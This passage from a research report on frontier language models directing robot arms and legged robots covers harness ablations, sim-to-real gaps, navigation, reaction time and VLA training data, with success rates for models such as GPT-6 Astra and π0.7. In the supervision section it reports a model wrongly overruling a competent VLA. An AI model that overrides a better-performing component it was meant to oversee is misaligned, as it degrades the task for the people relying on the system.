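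Huang and colleagues similarly tested their own harness with parts removed, using Astra on ten picking tasks with one attempt at each. The full version completed nine tasks, the version without depth measurements completed eight, and the version without a description of the gripper's shape completed seven. Ten attempts are too few to say much about success, but the effect on time was clearer. Without the gripper description, Astra needed 52 decisions per task instead of 17, and the average time rose from 33 minutes to 68.

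In a test of memory, Astra completed all four versions of the block-in-box task when it could see a record of its earlier actions, but only two when it could not. In both failures, it picked up the block and then kept trying to place it in the same way.

Astra completed eight of the ten picking tasks when it controlled the joints directly, and did so in 20 minutes instead of 33. Embo-Harness, by contrast, found direct joint control much worse. The results probably differ because these tasks were easier and because the harness gave Astra the hand's position for the current joint angles, which let it adjust the joints a little at a time. Even the finding that models are bad at joint control may therefore depend on the interface.

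People must supply the gripper's description, the camera measurements and the arm's limits, but only once for each robot. The yardstick allows this because it rules out preparing the building, not the robot. Astra also stored chess pieces with four different robots through the same interface, after engineers had given the harness each robot's dimensions. This supports Isola's premise that one model can operate many bodies, at least for arms with grippers.

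Better models still improve results. With the same harness and tasks, Claude Opus 5 completed at most 12% of LIBERO-10 attempts, while its successor, Opus 5.5, completed 33%. The small GPT-6 Luna completed none at any effort level. Cost is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. An attempt with Astra at high effort cost about $7, and one with Sol, which succeeded 33% of the time, cost less than $2.

### From the simulator to a physical arm

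The table shows Astra's success rates on some of these tests. The figures for RoboLab-120, Wu's physical tasks and LIBERO-10 come from the studies described above, and the rest come from the attempts that *AgentRoboCritic* analysed.

| Test | Arm | Success |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-MAX | Simulated | 98% of 64 attempts |
| Meta-World+ | Simulated | 98% of 50 |
| RoboLab-120, with Embo-Harness | Simulated | 83% |
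| Astranomy | Simulated | 52% of 56 |
| LIBERO-10 | Simulated | 44% of 100 |
| RoboDojo | Simulated | 22% of 2,100 |
| Wu's four tasks, with Embo-Harness | Physical | 75% of 20 |
| StationeryBench | Physical | 7% of 100 |

Astranomy, Nvidia's study of Astra as a robot controller, uses tasks from RoboLab-120. According to Espinola and colleagues, Nvidia tried several setups, in which Astra generated movements directly, called tools, or supervised pretrained robot policies. Astra's 52% score covers only the 56 attempts in the analysis, not the full benchmark. Failed grasps accounted for 77% of the failures in those attempts.

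The simulated results alone range from 22% to 98%, so the choice of tasks matters at least as much as whether the arm is simulated or physical. The best evidence on how simulated and physical arms compare comes from Wu and colleagues, who built a physical set-up that closely matched their simulated one. With Embo-Harness, the physical arm succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts: five of five at stacking blocks, five of five at packing fruit, three of five at putting flowers in a vase, and two of five at turning on the tap of a toy sink. With their basic harness, it succeeded in 7 of 20 (35%), compared with 43% on the 20 simulated tasks. Both harnesses did only slightly worse on the physical arm than in simulation.

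With only 20 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%. The researchers also chose the tasks. The failures occurred when the model had to find something small, such as the switch on the tap, or see an opening that was no longer in view of the tilted wrist camera.

Results were much worse on StationeryBench, the larger of the two physical tests. It comes from Robocurve, a start-up that tests AI models on physical robots, and involves two arms handling objects on a desk. Astra completed 7 of 100 attempts, the lowest score in the table. A third of its failures were movements that stopped too early or releases that it didn't finish, and it corrected only 32% of its failures, compared with 57% on RoboDojo. The attempts were also shorter, at about 15 movements each against 50 on RoboDojo, which left less time for recovery. Two arms are harder to control than one,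 so the physical setting can't be the only reason for the low score.

In its launch statement, Y Combinator's *Robocurve*, Robocurve warns that models that look strong in simulation can do much worse on real hardware. The company sells an alternative to simulation, so it has an interest in this view. It also reports that an earlier frontier model, Claude Fable 5, completed simple tasks with physical arms and sometimes did better than MolmoAct2, one of the best open VLAs. The statement gives no success rates, so it is unclear how often Claude Fable 5 did better.

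Huang and colleagues also had Astra control a physical two-armed robot. Using ordinary camera images, it slowly picked up cups and blocks and stacked the blocks. It repeatedly failed to fold a towel until the researchers added depth measurements, and it never finished folding a garment that needed several folds. The researchers did not report how many attempts each task took.

Skill at picking up, moving and stacking rigid objects seems to carry over from simulation reasonably well if the cameras and the arm resemble the simulated ones. Tasks that involve tight fits, soft materials or two arms carry over less reliably. Tabletop tests leave out even more of what entry requires. The arm is usually fixed in place, the objects are light and within reach, and nothing resists the arm. A robot that pulls on something heavy has to brace itself, or the force may move the robot instead of the object.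 Tabletop success therefore shows that a frontier model can find a target and correct its aim, which entry requires, but not much about how well it handles force.

Running the same tasks on a physical robot and a simulated copy of it, with the same model and harness, would measure the sim-to-real gap much better than comparing unrelated benchmarks. Robocurve's free test software, Inspect Robots, can already run a model on both.

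## Walking, finding the way and reacting in time

Unlike a robot arm on a table, which starts within reach of everything it needs, a robot entering a building has to get to what it needs without falling over and keep track of where it is. Anthropic's *Claude plays robotics*, in which Berman and colleagues compared twelve language models in July 2026, covers the widest range of these abilities. All twelve predate GPT-6 Astra, and newer models have overcome some of the limits the study found. But the researchers tested the models with several bodies, interfaces and aids, so their results still give the best explanation of why frontier models fail at movement.

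### Controlling a body

The simplest bodies were toys in a physics simulator, such as a pendulum that had to balance upside down and a pair of pinball flippers that had to keep a ball in the air. The others were simulated versions of real robots: a four-legged Unitree Go2 with 12 joints, a humanoid Unitree G1 with 29 joints, and a seven-joint arm on a fixed base. The researchers also ran informal trials on a physical Go2.

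A model could control these bodies in four ways:

- It could choose each movement itself, as motor forces on the legged robots or small hand movements on the arm.
- It could write a Python program that then ran the robot alone.
- It could train a new controller by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out movements in simulation and learns from rewards that the model has defined.
- It could steer a walking controller or a VLA that people had already trained.

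On the Go2, a four-legged robot, models usually did better by writing a program than by choosing forces one step at a time. Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all wrote programs that balanced the robot for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 wrote similarly good programs but did far worse when they set the forces themselves. Setting forces step by step requires a model to get a long series of separate decisions right, instead of writing one rule that the program applies at every step. Opus 4.6 could keep the Go2 balanced this way but could not get it to stand up.

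The humanoid was much harder to control. No model got the simulated G1 to stand up from a collapsed pose, although later Claude models were better at balancing it when it started on its feet. Slow responses can't explain the failure, because the researchers paused the simulator while a model worked out its next command. Letting the models train a controller for up to four hours didn't solve the problem either. The failure matters most for a model that designs its own robot, because a commercial humanoid already comes with a controller.

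Astra has not clearly overcome this limit. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), a team at the robot company Galbot gave it a somewhat easier task. Astra wrote out how a simulated G1 should move, and a pretrained controller tried to follow the description. Astra had to supply 1,625 numbers for each half-second of movement, including the position and speed of all 29 joints. On the first attempt at an obstacle course, the robot advanced about 1.6 m and fell. On the next three, it stayed upright but barely moved. Before the fifth, the researchers gave Astra a recording of a walking robot. The simulated robot then travelled 3.8 m in 30 seconds but never reached the main obstacles. A specialist planner finished the same course in 13 seconds.

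Astra kept notes from one attempt to the next, so the five attempts are one trial of learning rather than five independent tests. Still, the result agrees with the July study. Frontier models can't yet produce a walk by specifying numbers for the joints. The numbers are hard to get right because each joint can be within its limits while the movement as a whole makes no sense.

Direct control of the arm has improved much more. In July the best model, Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of its attempts at simulated kitchen tasks, and several models completed none. Astra has since scored 44% on LIBERO-10, a related set of tasks, though with a different harness. In the July study, the researchers also gave the models a cursor, a red cross that they could move around the wrist camera's image to find out what was at a given point and how far away it was. On ten of the tasks, the cursor raised Mythos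 Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Colouring the whole image by distance made little difference, so the models evidently needed a precise measurement at the right point more than they needed extra information across the whole image.

### When supervision does harm

In the July study, a frontier model supervised a VLA called MolmoAct, accepting, changing or replacing each movement MolmoAct proposed. The pair did much better than the frontier model alone, but on the 40 standard tasks it did substantially worse than MolmoAct alone with every frontier model tested. Mythos Preview, generally the strongest model in the study, was a worse supervisor here than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overruled MolmoAct more often than it should have.

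Suppose, for example, that 95 of a VLA's 100 proposed movements are good. A supervisor that replaces one in ten of the good ones with something worse, and corrects half of the bad ones, spoils about ten movements and repairs two or three. The same supervisor would greatly help a VLA with only 40 good proposals in 100, because it would spoil four and repair 30. Supervision is therefore most useful in unfamiliar situations, where the VLA is least reliable. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all, Mythos Preview completed a significant share.

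Newer models seem to be better supervisors. In several sets of arm tasks, the Galbot team found that Astra and a VLA together succeeded more often than the VLA alone. But on one task, setting up a mug at a coffee machine, the VLA alone succeeded in three of five attempts and the two together in none.

The same risk applies to walking. A frontier model that steers a robot through a good walking controller should leave the gait to the controller and decide only where to go.

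### Finding the way before Astra

Language models in 2025 struggled to decide where a robot should go, even when other software handled almost all of the movement. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) used a wheeled robot with a laser scanner and ready-made software that built a map, avoided obstacles and planned paths. To find a package of butter and deliver it, the language model only had to choose destinations, look at photographs and exchange messages with people. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of its attempts. Three people who steered the robot remotely with the same tools, and who did not know the building, averaged 95%.

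Part of this gap is unrelated to entering buildings. For example, every model failed to notice that the person waiting for the butter had moved, and most left before the person had confirmed taking it. The route-planning test is more relevant. The researchers limited each movement to 4 m, so the model had to divide a long route into stages. The models kept choosing points on a straight line to the destination, even when a wall was in the way. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in three of its five attempts, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck, because repeated failures had let the robot drift round the corner.

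The human operators succeeded every time with the same robot and tools, so the problem must have been the models, not the robot. The argument for a timeline of a few years depends on this kind of remote-control comparison, but this is a small example, and rolling across an office floor requires very little physical ability.

The models were also poor at judging what the robot could do. They began to avoid stairs only after the researchers told them that the robot had wheels. Even then, one model drove the robot closer to some stairs to photograph them and warn people about them, and the robot went over the edge.

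Berman and colleagues made navigation harder by removing the map. In eleven simulated tasks, a model steered the Go2 through a pretrained walking controller, with only a forward-facing camera for vision and, in one task, no camera. The tasks included getting through a maze, finding a red ball hidden behind screens, and returning to the starting point after the markers along the route had vanished. Mythos Preview did best, with an average score of 54 out of 100, while Opus 4.6 scored about 40. The scores include partial progress, so Mythos Preview did not necessarily complete half the tasks.

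The researchers asked the models to walk a physical Go2 around one loop of an office corridor using only vision. Every model failed, whatever harness the researchers tried. Some walked past the opening where they should have turned. Others acted as if they had already entered the next corridor, so they turned again and went the wrong way. These trials were few and informal, but a person could do the task after a glance at the building.

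### Why the models got lost

The main problem was that the models lacked a reliable sense of the robot's position and direction, not that they failed to recognise objects. In another trial on the physical Go2, most models could find a table marked with a large blue cross, but the older ones often missed it on the way there while reporting that they were getting closer. A camera only shows what is in front of the robot, so the model has to infer where the robot is and which way it is facing from how the view changes. Small errors then grow with distance. A robot that is 10° off course ends up about 3.5 m to one side after 20 m (20 × sin 10°), which is more than the width of most corridors.

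The researchers' tests of different aids support this explanation. A "compass", which added the robot's heading in degrees to the text the model received, improved the score in every configuration tested. Colouring the camera image by distance or marking its centre had little effect. A view from behind and above the robot raised Mythos Preview's score by almost 11 points but slightly lowered Opus 4.6's. Like the cursor, the compass gives the model a measurement that it would otherwise have to estimate from a picture. Most commercial robots can already estimate their heading, so the forecast should allow a model to use a compass.

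Misleading images caused other failures. The mark at the centre of the image helped a model detect that the robot was drifting to one side of a corridor, but in another run the model treated a small rubbish bin to the left of the mark as out of the way. The robot walked into the bin, caught a leg on it and dragged it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast steered the robot towards a glass door that reflected the marked table, until the researchers stopped it.

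The researchers used the arm to test the effect of a shorter memory. They deleted most of the record of each attempt, keeping only the first ten turns and the latest six or twelve. Only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse, so the other models must have been relying mainly on their last few steps. Those are enough for picking up a plate, because nearly everything that matters is still in view. In a building, however, the robot may need to know which of three identical doors it came through fifty turns ago. The experiment did not test navigation directly, but the researchers attributed the failures in the office corridor mainly to vision and memory.

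The models also planned badly when they could not see the result of each step. In the task without a camera, they received a plan of an L-shaped corridor and had to write out every movement in advance. Most struggled at first, but Mythos Preview did well after one practice run, and the others improved with more. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 ever succeeded, even after twenty practice runs, which suggests they had learned one sequence of movements rather than how to plan a route. A robot with a working camera can avoid the problem by moving a little and looking again, but this takes time. The obvious way to save time is to send several movements at once, which requires planning without feedback.

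### Finding the way with Astra

Astra is much better at navigation than the models of July. In *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave it written directions for 100 routes through simulated buildings. One route led out of a closet, across a bedroom and into a bathroom. Astra had one camera and no map, compass or depth sensor. It could move forward in steps of 25 cm, turn in steps of 15° and decide when to stop. An attempt succeeded if Astra stopped within 3 m of the destination.

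Astra succeeded 76% of the time at medium reasoning effort and 81% at the highest setting. The best earlier result without special training was 66%, and the best from a network trained for navigation was 72%, though on a larger set of routes. Astra could also backtrack to correct mistakes. On one route, it entered the wrong bedroom, returned to the kitchen and found the right way. At the highest setting, it visibly corrected itself in 44 attempts, 23 of which succeeded.

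The Galbot team ran similar tests and added a harder one, in which Astra received only the name of an object to find. A robot in an unfamiliar building is more likely to face this task, since nobody will have given it directions. The table shows the results of 50 attempts at each test, again without a compass, map or depth sensor. The last column compares the shortest possible route with the one Astra took when it succeeded.

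| Test | Astra's success | Best specialist network | Shortest route as a share of Astra's route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions (R2R) | 78% | 70% | 84% |
| Following directions (RxR) | 92% | 72% | 84% |
| Finding an object (MP3D) | 56% | 20% | 40% |
| Finding an object (HM3D) | 82% | 66% | 53% |

The last column comes from a standard measure called success weighted by path length:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

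Here N is the number of attempts, Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, lᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and pᵢ is the length of the route taken. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average ratio for the successful attempts. For the second object test, that is 43.7 / 82, or 53%. Astra therefore followed directions quite efficiently but wandered a lot when it had to search. In 15 of the 100 searches, it used all 500 steps without ending the search itself.

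These results supersede the July findings in one respect, because a frontier model can now find its way through simulated buildings without a compass. But they may exaggerate the improvement. The simulated robot is little more than a moving camera, and unless something blocks it, it turns 30° when told to, so Astra can keep track of its heading by adding up its commands. The simulated Go2 in the July study had legs and could turn less than the model had asked, as physical robots often do. The 3 m allowance is also generous, since a robot that stops 3 m short of a door has not reached it. Dai and colleagues add that nobody outside OpenAI knows how much navigation data Astra was trained on.

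Astra was also inconsistent. Across six runs of the same 100 routes, it always succeeded on 62, always failed on eight and had mixed results on the other 30. Many of the failures ended far from the destination. In one, it stopped 14.5 m from the right place, at a fireplace with pale seats beside it that matched the directions. In another, the view stayed the same after eight commands to move forward, probably because something was in the way, and the robot ended the attempt 35 m from its destination. Trying again from the start would get a robot through many of the 30 mixed routes but would do little for the eight that always failed.

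Long routes with several destinations remain a weakness. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) compares Astra's performance on twelve benchmarks. With demonstrations to study and up to ten times the usual number of steps, Astra followed simple route directions about 90% of the time. Its success rate was lowest on a benchmark of long routes, where the extra steps helped only a little. It would get stuck on the way to one destination, lose track of its plan and wander. Berman and colleagues described the same failure to keep track over shorter distances.

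Results with physical robots are also much weaker than those in simulation. In the same report, Astra completed 9 of 23 navigation and search trials with a wheeled robot (39%). With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 59%. No published test seems to have repeated the office corridor loop with Astra, so it is unclear whether Astra could now complete the loop, which every model failed in July. For entry, the most relevant finding is probably that Astra can follow a short route past a few landmarks, because getting from a path to a door and into the next room requires little more. Finding one particular room in a large building requires keeping track of the route over a long distance, which Astra still cannot do.

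### The gap in reaction time

Better navigation has not made the models any faster. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 decisions a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. Without extended reasoning, the models made 0.2 to 0.4 decisions a second, or one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The gap is

83 / 0.4 ≈ 208 times, or log₂ 208 ≈ 7.7 doublings
83 / 0.2 = 415 times, or log₂ 415 ≈ 8.7 doublings

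The models would therefore have to double in speed about eight or nine times, which would take eight or nine years if their speed doubled every year, or about four years if it doubled every six months.

Reasoning adds to the delay, and the most capable models have so far been slower than less capable ones. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds per turn at high reasoning effort. In the Galbot team's walking trial, Astra averaged 40 seconds per call and needed 250 calls for 30 seconds of simulated movement, so one attempt took nearly three hours. The specialist planner needed about 0.08 seconds per plan.

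Speed alone would not be enough either. In the July tests and in Astra's walking trial, the simulator paused while the models responded, and they still couldn't stand a humanoid up or walk it to its goal. To balance a robot by choosing each movement, a frontier model would need a better understanding of how bodies move and would also have to be much faster.

### What a pretrained controller takes over

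A pretrained controller can keep the robot balanced, and in the Galbot team's humanoid tests it ran 50 times a second. The frontier model then only has to change the robot's speed or direction before the robot walks into something. If the robot moves at speed v and can safely travel a distance d between looks, the model needs to make v/d decisions a second. A robot walking at half a metre a second with 2 m of clear floor ahead needs one decision every four seconds, which a fast model can manage if it doesn't reason at length.

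A slower model can make the robot stop and wait. If it covers a distance D in stages of length d, and each decision takes L seconds, the whole journey takes

T = (D/d) × (d/v + L)

A robot that walks at half a metre a second and stops after each metre for a decision would take 4 minutes to cover 20 m if each decision takes 10 seconds, and 14 minutes if each takes 40. The delay slows the robot but doesn't prevent it from arriving. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Astra sent commands to the manufacturer's controller on a physical G1, and the robot turned and walked to its target in all three trials. The robot spent about 90% of its time waiting for Astra's decisions.

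Some movements remain hard even with a controller. On HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for humanoids, the Galbot team let Astra direct pretrained whole-body controllers. Astra reached the pass mark on 6 of 30 tasks, including walking, crawling and getting through a maze, though it had exact measurements of its surroundings that a physical robot would lack. In two attempts at stairs, the robot fell once and retreated once. Problems often arose between stages, when a change of posture or contact upset the next movement. A controller built for stairs might avoid this problem, but Astra couldn't make up for the lack of one.

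### Events that will not wait

The controller handles slips and small pushes because it can detect them in the joints. It can't detect that a person has stepped in front of the robot or that something nearby is about to fall. The frontier model can recognise such things in an image, but often too late.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also describes trials in a simulated flat, where the simulator kept running while Astra worked out what to do. In one run, Astra watched an egg in a pan and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. That decision took 8 seconds and later steps took longer, so Astra didn't turn the burner off until about 90 seconds after the egg had set, by which time the egg was charred. In another run, Astra pushed at a tap that it should have turned, and the sink overflowed. Neither the charring nor the overflow was fast by human standards.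 These runs illustrate the problem, but the paper describes too few of them to show how common it is.

During an entry, an occupant is likely to be the fastest-changing thing in the building. Someone walking at a normal pace crosses a 5 m room in under four seconds. In the July study, a decision based on one or two images usually took 5 to 15 seconds even without reasoning, so the person could reach the robot, push it over or shut a door before it responded, and at Astra's pace could do all three. Results from simulators that pause while the model decides are therefore a poor guide to entry into an occupied building.

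Faster software could take over some of these reactions. The robot in *Butter-Bench* already avoided obstacles without the language model. Sharrock and colleagues also note that the robot maker Figure directed its robots with a much smaller language model than the leading ones, which reduces the delay. A small model on the robot could make it stop, back away or steer round a person while the frontier model worked out a new plan. This arrangement would not need frontier models to double in speed eight or nine times. But the small model would have to recognise which events are urgent, and a person trying to stop the robot won't always behave like the people in its training data.

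## Robot skills in unfamiliar places

Training data limits both how well a robot handles objects and how it reacts to people. When a frontier model directs a VLA, the VLA supplies most of the physical skill, which it learned in particular rooms with particular objects. In an unfamiliar building, the robot would have to use that skill where nobody has recorded a robot at work.

### How developers train a VLA

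Developers need recordings of robots at work to train a VLA. Usually, a person operates the robot remotely while a computer stores the camera images, joint positions and commands. An operator does each task hundreds of times, according to the roboticist who set the household challenges that Physical Intelligence attempted (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Scientific American).

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe the VLA that Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026. In slightly simplified notation, training adjusts the network to maximise the average of

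log π( a(t), …, a(t+H) | o(t−T), …, o(t), C )

Here o(t) is what the cameras and joint sensors record at time t, C is the instruction and any other guidance, and a(t) to a(t+H) are the commands that the robot received next. π is the probability the network gives to those commands. The network therefore learns to move as a skilled operator did in similar situations. When controlling a robot, π0.7 predicts 50 commands at a time, which is one second of movement on most of its robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, and the network predicts again. Each prediction takes at most about an eighth of a second.

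Robots that learn by imitating recordings of operators see few examples of how to recover from mistakes, because good operators seldom make them. A robot that drifts slightly off course sees something the recordings don't contain, makes a worse movement, and drifts further. Practising the task on the robot itself with reinforcement learning helps, and Physical Intelligence published a method for this in November 2025.

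π0.7 also learned from recordings of such practice, including failures. To keep it from copying the failures, people scored the recordings for quality from 1 to 5 and marked the mistakes. When the robot works, the software asks for quality 5 and no mistakes. Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 did significantly worse at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes if they left out either the labels or the practice recordings.

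### Where the data comes from

The internet's text contains exactly what a language model has to produce, which is words. Its videos don't contain what a VLA has to produce. A video of someone opening a drawer shows how the hand moved, but not the motor commands that would make a robot's arm do the same. Robot companies therefore have to create most of their data, and each way of doing so leaves something out:

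| Source | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Camera images matched to the commands that moved the robot | Most of the world's buildings; force and touch, unless the robot has sensors for them |
| People wearing cameras or sensors | Skilled work in many real places | Robot commands; force and touch, unless the equipment measures them |
| Simulation | Huge numbers of attempts, with every position and force known | Anything the programmers left out; accurate forces from soft, sticky or worn objects |
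| World models | Varied, realistic scenes learned from video | Events unlike those in the video; force and touch |
| Robots in use | Real failures in real places | Places and tasks that robots can't yet manage; touch, if the robots lack sensors |

Teleoperation gives the most directly usable data but takes a lot of work. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for Epoch AI, reports that a Google DeepMind robot trained on 2,000 demonstrations succeeded 70% of the time at lacing shoes from an easy starting position. With messier starts, it succeeded only 40% of the time after 3,000 demonstrations.

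Recording people is cheaper and reaches more places. The San Francisco start-up Asimov sends cleaners wearing sensors into people's homes. According to the Economist article in Hindustan Times, the first three hours are free and later visits start at $10 an hour, apparently because recording the same home again is worth less than recording a new one. Sacra's *Figure's Home-Data Strategy* reports that another company, Sunday, uses sensor gloves in more than 500 households. The robot maker Figure collects video of people in homes, offices and warehouses, and its model learned to navigate cluttered homes from such video alone. Navigation requires little knowledge of force, though, so this doesn't show that video alone can teach a robot to handle objects.

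Cameras can replace touch for some tasks. Physical Intelligence's robots have no force sensors, and the roboticist who set the challenges had expected them to need force sensing for jobs such as spreading peanut butter. More demonstrations were enough. This weakens Brooks's argument that dexterity needs touch, but only for tasks that the robot has practised many times. A robot that has learned from pictures how far to move one particular knife may still push an unfamiliar stiff object too hard or too gently.

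Deployed robots could eventually supply the most varied data, because they would record their own failures wherever customers put them. Few can do this yet. The Economist article cites a finding by the research firm Counterpoint that over 60% of robot shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or data collection, and a robot that performs on a stage collects little data about places such as hallways.

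### Simulation and the blind gymnast

Simulation is the cheapest way for a robot to practise, and it works well for balance. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a model that handles balance in a separate layer from seeing and acting. Figure trained the balance layer entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments, and says it transferred directly to physical robots.

To make this possible, engineers vary the simulator's settings at random. Let ξ stand for one set of settings, such as the robot's weight, the friction of the floor and the delay in the motors. Training then looks for the controller π with the best average score over many settings:

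maximise E[ score(π, ξ) ]

If the physical robot behaves like one of the simulated versions, the controller should work on it without further training.

Simulating a million levels of friction won't prepare a robot for a kerb if none of the simulations includes one, which is why Jim Fan's "blind gymnast" falls.

The sim-to-real gap is narrow for balance, which depends mainly on things a simulator's settings describe well. It is wider for handling objects, where success depends on details such as how much a drawer sticks.

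World models may fill some of the gaps. Developers use them to generate practice scenes and to test VLAs before trying them on robots. π0.7 also uses one while controlling a robot. This world model draws what the robot's cameras should see a few seconds later, when the current step is finished, and the VLA moves the robot to make the real view match. The world model was trained on pictures and videos from the web, so it may be able to draw a type of appliance open even if no robot has ever opened one.

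Ai and colleagues tested this by asking a robot to move food from a microwave to a fridge, when its recordings showed only food being moved from the fridge to the microwave. Without the drawn images, the robot tended to repeat the recorded task, and the researchers judged the images critical to success. The method still does much less than the planner LeCun has in mind, and its images don't show how much force to use, such as how hard to pull a drawer.

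### π0.7 in new rooms

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from its training data. They wrote 14 scenarios, each with three to six instructions, such as to put items away or wipe up a spill. π0.7 followed far more of the instructions than its developer's earlier models did.

The researchers scored each instruction separately, which gives higher scores than counting completed scenarios would. If a robot follows 80% of instructions and its failures are independent, it completes about 51% of scenarios with three instructions (0.8³) and 26% of those with six (0.8⁶).

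Six rooms are also very few. Even if π0.7 had done well in all six, it might do well in only about 61% of such rooms, because a robot with that success rate would still have a 5% chance of six successes in a row (0.61⁶). By the same arithmetic, meeting the building-entry yardstick would take many buildings. To show with 95% confidence that a robot can get into at least 90% of buildings, researchers would have to test it at about 29 different ones without a failure (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05), and repeated attempts at one building, even a thousand, would not be a substitute.

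Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time at tasks in its training data and 60–80% of the time at new tasks, or at familiar tasks on a robot that has never done them. This is much better than failing at everything unfamiliar, which Hurst's objection to relying on more data might suggest. But it isn't enough to enter a building reliably if doing so takes several unfamiliar actions in a row.

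One of these results compares AI with remote control. Ai and colleagues had π0.7 fold T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all its recordings of folding came from smaller arms. They also asked ten of their most experienced operators, who had folded shirts with the smaller arms, to try the heavy ones for the first time. The operators had three attempts each and succeeded 80.6% of the time, while π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time. π0.7 also changed its technique to suit the larger arms, gripping the cloth from directly above instead of at an angle. The operators had no chance to practise and would probably have improved quickly, but the result still supports the view that software can catch up with remote control.

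### The air fryer

Physical Intelligence's best-known test of an unfamiliar task required a robot to open an air fryer, put in a sweet potato and close the fryer. Given only the overall instruction, the robot made a few false starts and finished part of the task, according to *π0.7* (2026). It did much better when a person talked it through the task one step at a time. The researchers then used that person's instructions to train a second network to give the steps. With this network, the robot did roughly as well as it had with a live coach, and nobody had to record any new movements.

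The wording made a large difference. According to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can*, a researcher at the company recalled that an early version of the experiment succeeded 5% of the time, and that half an hour spent improving the explanation raised this to 95%. If that is typical, many failures on unfamiliar tasks come from poor instructions rather than a lack of physical skill. Astra's better grip on a pot after it received detailed advice is consistent with this.

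A frontier model could do the coaching. It can already explain roughly how an air fryer works, and Anthropic found that newer models are better at recognising when a VLA's proposed movement will fail. A robot with a human coach could meet only the second grade of the yardstick, reliable entry with a person helping. If a frontier model coached as well as a person, the same robot might achieve reliable entry without human help.

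It is unclear how new the task was. Physical Intelligence searched its training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some from the public DROID dataset. The company considers these quite different from what its robot did. The Decoder disagrees in *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, noting that in the DROID clip a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is nearly the same task.

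The Decoder's objection is a fair criticism of the claim that π0.7 can invent skills, but it matters less for whether robots can enter unfamiliar buildings and work there. Ai and colleagues concede that nobody can say for certain which tasks are new to a model trained on so much data, but argue that recombining familiar pieces is useful anyway. A robot needs far fewer recordings if it only has to have seen something similar to each object in a building, rather than the object itself.

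### Figure and Google DeepMind

Helix 02 controls a humanoid's whole body, from its legs to its individual fingers (eWeek, *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy*, February 2026). It receives signals from fingertip touch sensors and palm cameras, so its recordings can include some of the touch information that Brooks says robots lack. There is less evidence about its performance in unfamiliar places than about π0.7's. Rivière and Denain noted that month that Figure's robots had loaded and unloaded a dishwasher, but that the company had not shown them doing this in new kitchens.

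Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026, can also control an entire humanoid. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a division of labour in which one model plans the steps and checks progress while a VLA makes the movements. According to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the company's own charts give these success rates for a humanoid called Apollo:

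| Task | Success |
|---|---|
| Picking things up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Picking things up from a table | 68.4% |
| Picking things up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Sealing a zip-lock bag | 40% |

The two light-bulb results fit the earlier finding that frontier models often fail to move a held object accurately to its target. A robot screwing in a bulb must first line it up with the socket's thread, which isn't necessary when the bulb is already in the socket.

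A smaller version of the model runs on the robot itself and can learn to control a new two-armed body from a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. The yardstick would allow this preparation.

Results for the previous version show more clearly which kinds of novelty cause trouble. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports progress scores, which give credit for partly finished tasks. The model scored 0.83 in familiar conditions, 0.81 when the scene looked different, 0.76 with unfamiliar instructions, 0.70 on new tasks and 0.54 when it had to adapt its movements, for example to an object of a different shape. An unfamiliar building always looks different, but that seems to lower the score only slightly. How often the building requires an unfamiliar movement matters more for entry.

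### How much outsiders have checked

All the success rates above for π0.7 and the Gemini models come from their developers. Physical Intelligence compared π0.7 mainly with its own earlier models, and its team acknowledged that robotics lacks standard tests, according to AIChief's *Physical Intelligence's robot AI solves novel tasks autonomously*. Google offers the VLAs in Gemini Robotics 2 only to early-access partners, which limits who can test them.

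Testing robots is also expensive and laborious, because somebody has to own the robot and put every object back after each attempt. RoboArena, a community project, tries to share this burden among volunteers, who compare pairs of robot models. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* explains that the project turns the results into ratings like those for chess players. A rating shows which of two models is better, but both could still fail to open most doors. The system is also open to abuse. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams volunteered as assessors and then often left their assigned evaluations unfinished.

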